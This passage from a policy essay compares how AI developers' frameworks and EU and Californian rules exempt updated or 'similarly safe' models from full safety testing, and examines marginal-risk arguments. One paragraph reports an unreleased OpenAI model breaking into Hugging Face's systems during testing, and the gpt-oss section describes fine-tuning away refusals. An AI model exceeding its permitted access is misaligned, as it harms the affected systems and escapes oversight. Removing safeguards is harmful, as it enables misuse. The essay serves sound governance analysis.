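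However, the rule depends on what counts as a later version. A developer can sell a model from a new main training run under an old name, or give a new name to an old model with a few months of extra training. If the rule goes by the name, marketing choices can affect which models get assessed. A rule based on how the developer made the model would be harder to manipulate, although extra training after the main run can now bring large gains in capability too.

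### Finding out that a gain is unexpected

Both rules are somewhat circular. OpenAI's staff need to know whether an update's capabilities have grown by an unexpected amount before they know whether the framework requires them to test it. Google DeepMind's staff need to know whether a version has new capabilities before they know whether to assess them. The most direct way to find out is to run the tests that the exemption would let them skip.

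OpenAI partly addresses this problem by running automated tests, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every model the framework covers before release. For each test, staff decide in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper studies. This works well for a new frontier model because nobody has to guess how capable it is before testing it.

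It works less well for updates, since OpenAI promises these tests only for models that the framework covers. An update whose gain looks ordinary falls outside the framework. Staff have other evidence, such as general benchmarks, training results and comments from early users. This evidence will reveal many surprises, though a general benchmark can miss a gain in one dangerous field.

An example with invented figures shows how much the automated tests could add. Suppose one update in 20 is far more capable than staff expected, and staff detect four out of five of these from the other evidence. One update in 100 is then released with a large gain that nobody has noticed, and the chance of at least one such miss in 20 updates is about 18%. If staff also ran the automated tests on every update and caught half of the remaining cases, the chance would fall to about 10%.

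A developer could therefore remove most of the circularity by running its automated tests on every update and using the exemption only to skip the written report and the deeper studies. Staff could also compare each score with the warning level for that test, to see how close the update was to the threshold as well as how far it had moved from its predecessor. OpenAI may already do this, but its framework doesn't require it.

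A company that sets the level of scrutiny by what it expects a model to do may scrutinize the model too little. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. There is no sign that the exemption for updates played any part in this decision about monitoring, but a developer using the exemption has to make the same kind of forecast.

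OpenAI responded by relying less on such forecasts. It now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. Staff still have to judge whether a model has reached Sol's level, but they no longer have to predict whether it will do something dangerous. The baseline is fixed and has no margin, so a model that only matches Sol must still be monitored.

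### What outsiders can check

The main argument for leaving these decisions to staff is that they can consider factors that a numerical threshold doesn't capture, such as a sudden gain in one field or a new use inside the company. They can also skip pointless work when a benchmark score rises for reasons unrelated to danger.

According to GovAI, Anthropic has argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. A finding that a model is "significantly more capable" now obliges Anthropic only to publish an analysis, so staff have less reason to avoid it. The same is true of OpenAI's scope rule as long as the automated tests are cheap, although a bad result could still lead to expensive safeguards. This makes the companies' judgements more believable, but at Anthropic that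 is partly because less now depends on them.

The main cost is that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its own rule.

| Requirement | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report every 3–6 months | its date and which public models it covers | whether it leaves out a risky internal model |
| Anthropic: analysis of a much better public model | whether an analysis came out | how staff decided what was "significant" |
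| Anthropic: analysis of a riskier internal model | usually nothing until it comes out | when the 30 days began |
| OpenAI: tests on every new frontier model | published results for major releases | most of the underlying evidence |
| OpenAI: tests on unexpectedly improved updates | little, if OpenAI treats the update as routine | what staff expected and what they found |
| Google DeepMind: assessment of materially better versions | public benchmark scores | how staff decided what was "material" |

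Outside reviewers have judged the policies as a whole more than these clauses. GovAI was rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more positive on closer study, mainly because Risk Reports explain the company's reasoning and cover internal models. It found that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way. But it also pointed out that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework", since outside review was required only in narrow circumstances. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "the central principle is trust", because the policy is so flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time.

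*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, praised the framework's more sensible structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The same criticism applies to the exemption for updates, which doesn't specify how confident staff must be that a gain is small.

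Both companies have added some checks. Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a report came out on time but would not decide whether Anthropic was right to call a gain insignificant.

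Better records would make these judgements easier to check without bringing back a fixed multiple. Before testing an update, staff could write down how much they expect it to improve and how large a gain they would treat as significant. Afterwards, they could record the results and the reason for any exemption. An auditor could then compare the forecast with the results and check whether staff changed their standard after seeing them. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a record when a model doesn't meet the policy's triggers. OpenAI promises to document reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions, but a routine update may never reach the group.

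In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, OpenAI also announced a pilot that will bring in assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and the publication of their findings. They are well placed to see evidence that the public can't. But their task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which doesn't obviously include checking the updates that OpenAI has decided not to test.

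## Comparison with a cleared model in European and Californian law

Signatories of the European Code of Practice also decide for themselves whether a new model is close enough to an old one, but they must meet written conditions and explain to a regulator how they met them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists these conditions in an appendix to its Safety and Security chapter. It calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model".

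A company claims "similarly safe" status separately for each systemic risk. Every signatory has to consider at least four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. A new model can therefore qualify as similarly safe on biological weapons and still need outside testing for cyberattacks.

### Conditions for the reference model

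The company must usually have put the reference model through the Code's full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the risks, the safeguards and the reasons for release. Alternatively, the reference model can be one that was on the market before the chapter came out on July 10, 2025.

The second option allows reference models that never went through the Code's process. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three qualify because of their release dates, regardless of what tests their developers ran. Without this option, there would have been no reference models until the first signatories had finished their first reports.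 The option matters less each year, since a new leading model will easily outscore one from early 2025. But it has no end date, so a company could still use it in 2028 for a small, cheap model.

The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, capabilities, safeguards, propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and affordances (the tools and access it has). The Code presumes that a company has this visibility into its own models. It presumes the same for another developer's model if the company has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The presumption about a company's own models is generous, because staff may know exactly how they built a model and still underestimate what it can do, as Anthropic's experience with missing elicitation techniques showed.

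Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For a model that predates the Code, this is the only condition that directly concerns safety.

The chapter doesn't directly settle whether an exempt model can later serve as a reference model, which affects whether small gains in capability can add up over successive exemptions. The better reading is that it can't, because a reference model that postdates the Code must have completed the full process, and the appendix describes exempt models as having skipped or reduced parts of it.

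### Conditions for the new model

Staff first have to identify the new model's risks and work out scenarios in which those risks could cause harm. The model qualifies only if staff don't reasonably foresee any scenario materially different from those for the reference model. Suppose the reference model could only answer questions, while the new one can also operate laboratory equipment. The new model might be no better at answering biology questions, but it could contribute to an attack in a different way.

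Next, staff compare the two models on relevant, up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks. None of the new model's scores may exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

The word "all" prevents a company from offsetting a large gain in one field with a loss in another. Such offsetting was possible under Anthropic's effective compute measure, where the result depended on how staff averaged the fields. But the company still chooses which benchmarks are relevant and decides whether an increase is minor.

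The benchmarks may be lightweight, but signatories must still follow the chapter's general rules for evaluations, which require reproducible results and elicitation at least as good as a realistic attacker's. The chapter exempts looser automated checks during development from those rules, but a company can't rely on those checks alone to claim the status.

The last condition covers what benchmarks miss. There must be no known difference between the models, including in their capabilities, affordances and safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

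A company might distill a small model from its large, fully assessed one. If the small model scores lower on every benchmark and the company offers it through the same service with the same filters, it is a natural candidate for the exemption. If the company instead lets anyone download it, the model may no longer qualify, even with the same benchmark scores, because users can strip out its safeguards and the company can no longer monitor what they do with it.

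Companies must also leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in the comparison. This margin covers measurement errors and gaps in what the company knows about the reference model, and isn't a buffer below a capability threshold. It is in tension with the tolerance for a negligible error. One company might treat a slightly higher score on a noisy benchmark as a tie, while another might call the new model no more capable only if it scored clearly lower. The second approach fits the requirement for a wide margin better, but the chapter gives no figure for the margin or the negligible error.

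### What the status spares

| Requirement | Does it apply to a similarly safe model? |
|---|---|
| In-house risk analysis and evaluations | yes |
| Model Report to the AI Office before release | yes, with a justification of the status |
| Independent outside evaluation before release | no, for risks where the status holds |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | no, for risks where the status holds |
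| Model Report update after a material change | yes |
| Model Report update every six months | no, if the status holds for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | no |
| Monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents | yes |

For other models, companies must give outside evaluators free access once the model is on the market. Evaluators must be able to test its most capable version, read its reasoning where available and try a version with the fewest safeguards. The publication requirement is weaker, because a company only has to publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If all of a company's models are similarly safe, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either.

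The exemption therefore mainly removes outside scrutiny. The developer still assesses a new model itself before the first release, so it has more evidence than a few benchmarks for deciding whether the model is similar to a cleared one. This makes the exemption less circular than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules for updates.

But a company may have to make this decision before the evidence is complete. The chapter suggests a public call of 20 business days to find outside evaluators, who then need about another 20 for most evaluations. If a company counts on the exemption and its own tests then reveal a material increase in risk, finding evaluators and waiting for their results could delay the release by about eight weeks. The chapter excuses a company that can't find qualified evaluators only if it started looking early. Staff facing this delay would be under pressure to conclude that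 the increase was minor.

The AI Office can check this conclusion because the company has to explain in its Model Report how both models meet the conditions and why no outsider tested the new one. How much protection this provides depends on whether the Office has enough experts to question the explanation. In July 2025, the chairs praised the Office's staff but warned that they were too few and constantly faced urgent deadlines. The chairs supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

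### If the reference model loses its standing

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if researchers find that it is far more useful to attackers than its developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for each model that depended on it. Otherwise, the dependent model loses its exemption, and the developer must complete every part of the assessment that it had skipped or reduced.

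Suppose a company exempted B because it was similar to A, and a serious incident involving A comes to light in March. If A loses its status that month, B can go without an outside evaluation until September. That is a long time if B has the same problem, which is likely given their similarity.

Other parts of the chapter make this delay less of a concern. The chapter lists a serious incident involving a "similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report, and the glossary counts a reference model and any model compared with it as similar. The incident with A may therefore require the company to reassess B within a reasonable time. If B's risks are no longer acceptable, the company has to restrict it, withdraw it or improve its safeguards before proceeding. The company has six months to restore the skipped requirements, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore a known danger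 in the meantime.

A company can also replace A with a more capable model that it has since fully assessed. This is sensible if the newer model's assessment is sound. B's exemption would then rest on stronger evidence.

### Updates to the same model

Many releases don't count as new models under European law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle.

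Until the next six-monthly report, a company that updates a model in this way must repeat the full assessment only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Otherwise, lighter tests are enough. If a deliberate change undermines the case, the company must finish the assessment before releasing the change. This is also a comparison exemption, and for updates it can save more work than the appendix does, since it removes the need for a full in-house assessment as well. Its baseline is fixed, because the company has to consider whether the case in its latest Model Report still holds.

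The six-monthly requirement applies to a company's most capable models on the market. A new report is due if a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed at all since the last one. The similarly safe status relaxes this requirement by allowing minor gains. Under the glossary, each version generally counts as a separate model in such comparisons, so a company can probably claim the status for an update as well as for a new model.

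The exemption could let a company's best model go a year or more without a new report. Suppose a company assesses version A in January and replaces it in March with B, which is slightly more capable but similarly safe for every identified risk. A needs no six-monthly reports because it is no longer on the market, and B is exempt from them. New tools, a serious incident or much better testing methods could still make a new report necessary, but only if staff notice the change and judge it to be material. With a six-month deadline, they would have to look again anyway.

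### OpenAI's version

OpenAI adopted the status in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. The framework lets OpenAI skip a six-monthly update in the same three situations as the Code, but the wording differs.

| Reason to skip the update | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| No change | capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | capabilities have not materially changed |
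| Successor on its way | the company will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month |
| Similarly safe | for each identified systemic risk | no mention of each risk |

In each case, OpenAI's wording is looser. Its first exception would cover a model with small gains. Under the Code, such a model would have to qualify as similarly safe, which would require benchmark results and a justification to the AI Office. OpenAI's second exception could excuse it from an update even if it later postponed the new model.

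These differences may not affect what OpenAI does. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary of the fuller framework that European rules require, so it may leave out qualifications. The AI Office is entitled to see the full text.

The summary also doesn't specify which models could serve as references for the exemption, which benchmarks staff would use or how large a gain they would consider minor. It doesn't state when outside testing is compulsory either. OpenAI "may" ask external experts, including independent evaluators, for help, whereas the Code requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. Similarly, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model, while the Code's signatories promise to run them throughout a model's life at trigger points they have chosen and justified.

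METR's template is closer to the Code. It keeps the condition that a model must be similarly safe for each identified risk, and its suggested trigger points for lighter tests include every doubling of effective compute and the end of every post-training phase. The numerical triggers that companies have dropped from their own policies could therefore return as a way to decide when to run a screening test. METR wrote the template to illustrate what the legal requirements might look like in practice and doesn't recommend it as an ideal policy.

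### Guidance and known uses

The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a company has complied with the AI Act. But the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

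The AI Office appears to have published no detailed guidance on when a model is similarly safe. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address which models and companies the Act covers, the exemptions for open-source models, and enforcement, but don't define a minor increase in capability or a negligible error. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that a meeting on July 17 covered using real-world information to monitor models after release. Such information could show that a reference model is riskier than its tests suggested.

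There also seems to be no public example of a company claiming the status. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a company sends its justification to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary for an exempt model.

### The exemption in California's 2024 bill

California legislators considered a comparison with much larger consequences. Early drafts of Senate Bill 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or to models with similar performance. The drafts also contained a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's safety requirements, such as having a written safety protocol and being able to shut the model down.

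A developer could claim this exemption if it could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for improvements to the model after training.

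It could also qualify by comparison. The new model had to perform worse on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than either of these:

- another model that already had a limited duty exemption;
- a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities.

The first option created a rolling baseline, since a model exempted by comparison could become the reference for the next one. But each new model had to score lower than its reference on every relevant benchmark, so scores could not rise from one exempted model to the next. An equal score on even one of those benchmarks would have disqualified a model.

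The second option would rarely have helped a developer of general-purpose models, because few companies would use more than 10^26 operations to train a model that was worse at everything than a smaller one. The option might have suited a specialized model that did poorly on general benchmarks.

Developers could claim the exemption before training, when they could only forecast the new model's scores. If a developer made an error in good faith, the drafts required it to report the error within 30 days of finishing training and to stop operating the model until it met the normal requirements. OpenAI's rule for "unexpectedly significant" gains also relies on a forecast, but has no comparable deadline for reporting that the forecast was wrong.

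The bill and the European Code also differ in what they require of a reference model. In California, the reference was an exempt model, which had to lack hazardous capabilities, so a weaker model was presumably harmless too, even without safeguards. A European reference model may have dangerous capabilities and still be acceptable because its developer has strong safeguards. A weaker model with poorer safeguards could be more dangerous than its reference, so a European company has to compare safeguards and access as well as capability.

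Legislators removed the limited duty exemption before the bill reached the governor.

### Substantial modification in state law

California's later law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026 and has no exemption for models weaker than a cleared one. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

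A model from a new training run needs a report even if it is no more capable than the previous model, while an update needs one only if the modification is substantial. Because the law's test is modification rather than capability, an update could be substantial if the developer removed a safeguard or gave the model new tools, even if its benchmark scores stayed the same.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The state can seek penalties if the developer doesn't follow its framework, which gives companies a reason to write a vague definition, since a precise one would be easier to enforce against them. The law also doesn't specify whether a developer should compare an update with the version in its last transparency report or with the version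 it released most recently.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also the company's framework for California, but it doesn't contain the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. In it, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, for example because post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. The framework leaves unclear whether OpenAI uses the same standard in California.

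Under the Californian law, small updates count cumulatively towards the threshold for a frontier model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't keep a model below the threshold by counting each round of training separately. But once the model is above the threshold, the total doesn't determine whether the next update needs a report.

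By contrast, the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of any changes in their models' capabilities. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. New York's governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the trigger for updates is probably similar in both states.

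### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The AI Act also compares models to decide which are subject to its rules on systemic risk. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass what the "most advanced" general-purpose models can do. A systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities. This comparison has no fixed reference model, because the most advanced models keep changing.

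A model can therefore leave the group without becoming any safer. Suppose the best models score 50 in a dangerous field one year and 90 two years later. A model that stays at 50 is then far behind the leaders, but if it could help someone plan an attack in the first year, it probably still can in the third. It may be less worrying if defences have improved or attackers can easily use better models, but the definition doesn't require either.

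Leaving the systemic-risk group exempts a developer from much more than having a model count as similarly safe under the Code. The developer of a similarly safe model must still assess it in-house, monitor it and report serious incidents. If a model no longer poses systemic risk within the meaning of the Act, its developer has none of these systemic-risk obligations for it.

In practice, a model doesn't automatically leave the EU AI Act's systemic-risk category when a better one comes out. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, and that compute doesn't fall as other models advance. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

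A developer can contest the presumption, but this is difficult. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must clearly show that the model poses no systemic risk. Showing that safeguards reduce the risk isn't enough, and it can be hard to prove that a dangerous ability will never emerge. The European Commission also has considerable freedom to decide which models count as the most advanced. If it has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment, and the Commission lists such requests among the documents it accepts.

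The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wanted it to apply to a small group of companies. They had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 would be subject to it, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to consider raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or using measures of capability. These changes would concentrate scrutiny on the newest models, but would also make it easier for older models to fall outside the chapter's scope while people were still using them.

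A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, proposes one such measure. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in how models' scores vary across many benchmarks, to reduce those scores to a few numbers representing general capability. Regulators could use these numbers to rank models trained in very different ways. They would still have to decide how far behind the leaders a model must fall before it leaves the group, because the Act's definition doesn't specify a distance.

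## Comparison with what other developers have released

Some developers also compare a new model with models that other companies have already released. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, one more model with the same abilities may add little danger. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing models and tools already pose.

The exemptions described so far let a model skip some testing because it is similar to one already assessed. A developer that argues from marginal risk has usually tested its model, and may have found it dangerous. It uses the comparison with a rival's model to justify releasing its own anyway, sometimes with weaker safeguards. The rival's model only has to be available, even if nobody has assessed it properly, so a carelessly released model can become the reference for other companies. The European Code sets stricter conditions for using a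 rival's model as a reference.

### The argument step by step

1. People who might misuse the new model can already get the dangerous capability from existing models.
2. The new model is at most slightly better at it.
3. The new model is no easier to obtain or use, and its safeguards are no weaker.
4. Releasing it therefore adds little risk.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the academic case for this kind of analysis in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers should compare the help an open model gives an attacker with the help available from a search engine or a closed model, which might be just as great. Researchers also need to establish how serious the threat already was and how well existing defences work. By this standard, they found the research of the time insufficient to show how much risk open models added, which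 is a problem for developers who call the added risk small as well as for critics who call it large.

Whether people can already get the capability depends on how the existing model is offered. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, train away its refusals and keep it permanently. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can ban users, strengthen the filters or withdraw the model. If a company releases an open-weight model because a closed one is already as capable, the release may turn limited, temporary access into permanent access.

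How much a new model appears to add depends on whether the developer compares it with the best single rival or with the best rival on each test. Suppose one existing model is good at planning an experiment and another at finding out why it failed. A new model that matches both at their specialities doesn't beat the best rival on either test. An expert could already have switched between the two older models, so the new one adds little. A novice who doesn't know which model to trust for which step might gain much more.

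A new model can add a lot of risk even if it is no more capable than another developer's model and its safeguards are just as strong. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards also stop 90%. The second model adds no risk if both sets of safeguards fail against the same people, but if they fail independently, 19% of attackers who try both will get through (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), almost twice the 10% who could before. The argument for an exemption is much stronger when the existing model is open-weight, because attackers can already use it without any safeguards.

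Even when a model adds little risk, a company might have good reason not to release it if the total risk is already high. Anthropic answers that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace of development, and lose its chance to do safety research. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

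### How company policies admit the argument

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a clause for cases where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same field, but only if:

- it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
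- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

The clause lets OpenAI relax safeguards but doesn't excuse it from testing. Its weakest condition is probably the one about overall risk, because OpenAI judges this after the rival's release has already raised the risk, so a change that would have looked reckless beforehand might seem minor.

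Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it came out. Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought the clause could create good incentives if companies agreed on what was dangerous, since OpenAI would be drawing public attention to a rival's irresponsible behaviour. But he also thought it would be easy to misuse as an excuse, especially if the rival's model was much less capable. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival, and a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable and that its protections included all of the rival's and more.

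Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" among other factors. The framework doesn't attach the three conditions to this factor. OpenAI could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without announcing that it had lowered its requirements, although it may intend the clause to cover all such cases. The section on accepting risk in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent clause, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could use this argument to meet its legal duties.

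Anthropic's 2026 policy relies more on disclosure and approval. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively low risks once one considers those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
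- how much this comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits it sees in keeping its models available or advancing further;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's own staff decide whether the industry's risk is "high" and whether the argument's role is "major", but the company must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its reports even when its own contribution is small.

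According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Anthropic also promised in its previous policy to use more conservative safeguards than the other developer. The new provisions on marginal risk don't include this promise, but Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what its competitors do.

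Comparison with competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can contain catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its own models until it can. This promise applies only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

The Frontier Model Forum found similar comparisons at other companies when it surveyed its members' policies. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives a material advantage over public research and existing tools. Google may adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully different from widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Google's test is easier to pass soon after those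 other models are released, because there has been little time for harm to occur or for anyone to trace it to them.

Meta has moved in the opposite direction. Its old policy focused on outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, so an attack that a rival's model already made possible would not have counted as new. Meta replaced this policy in April 2026, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

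Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* counts an outcome as new if people could not achieve it with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Its cyberattack scenarios also compare costs and time with a world that has no frontier AI. Meta must reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate or lower before deploying it, and the table of required measures includes no exception for what rivals have released. Meta does compare its models with other companies' models, but it does so to predict what its own can do and which assessments they need. A model can count as "critical" if it would "uniquely" enable an attack, which might exclude a model that only matches a rival's, but that model could still count as high-risk and need safeguards.

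Meta also has an exemption for updates to its own models. A minor modification inherits the original model's risk rating, even if it improves dangerous capabilities somewhat. Meta publishes a new report if an update materially increases those capabilities, crosses a risk threshold, or uses substantially more computation than the last version with a published report, so the baseline for computation stays fixed between reports.

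### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public attempt to measure marginal risk before a release is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, two open-weight models published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker knew how to train models and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

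The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without harming the model's general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, including laboratory instructions to which another model had added errors. They trained another version on 264 hacking challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text.

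"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harmful uses with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its High threshold. In biology, it also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
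| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about making biological threats | worse | within the margin of error of all three |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | worse | significantly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek, the only one tested |
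| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points worse | no comparison |

The hacking result comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which also reports a slightly higher score for o3 on practical knowledge. The study used a nearly finished version of the model, so its scores differ a little from those in the model card.

On both sets of protocol questions, every model scored below the expert benchmark. For the unpublished protocols, that benchmark was 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. No model completed an attack in a simulated computer network without hints. Extra training in hacking barely helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

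Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but didn't substantially advance the frontier. The Safety Advisory Group separately found that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore didn't have to rely on marginal risk alone to justify the release. If the model had reached High, releasing it would have been much more dangerous, and OpenAI would have had to justify it by the comparison with other open models.

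Some of the study's limitations probably made gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it is. The team didn't give the rival models the same malicious training, and in most of the biology tests only gpt-oss had a browser. With equal treatment, the rivals would probably have scored higher.

Other limitations could mean the study understated the danger. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data, and the team didn't test what would happen if an attacker put it back. Some margins of error were several points wide, so a result "within noise" doesn't show that two models were equal. The team also judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and acknowledged that models might differ in how easy they are to run or retrain. A model that needs less hardware can give more people the same capability. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics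 processor, and the smaller one runs with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Outside experts from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added the test with unpublished protocols, on which gpt-oss most clearly outperformed other open-weight models.

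The conclusion also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. At first, the main open-weight model it used for comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the maliciously trained gpt-oss generally outperformed in SecureBio's assessment. Partway through the work, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them capable enough that gpt-oss was not a significant step forward. These releases reduced the risk that gpt-oss appeared to add, although the model itself had not become safer.

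### How companies can raise the baseline for one another

Once a company has released gpt-oss or a similar model, rivals can include it in their own comparisons. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on the earlier scale, where the capability threshold is 100. Two companies each allow a new release to score up to 5 points above the best open-weight model available. If they take turns releasing models and use the whole margin each time, the eighth release reaches the threshold, even though no release added more than 5 points.

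Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any obvious jump, so they advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. A fixed baseline within a company's own series of models doesn't prevent risk creep if the company also compares its models with whatever its rivals have released.

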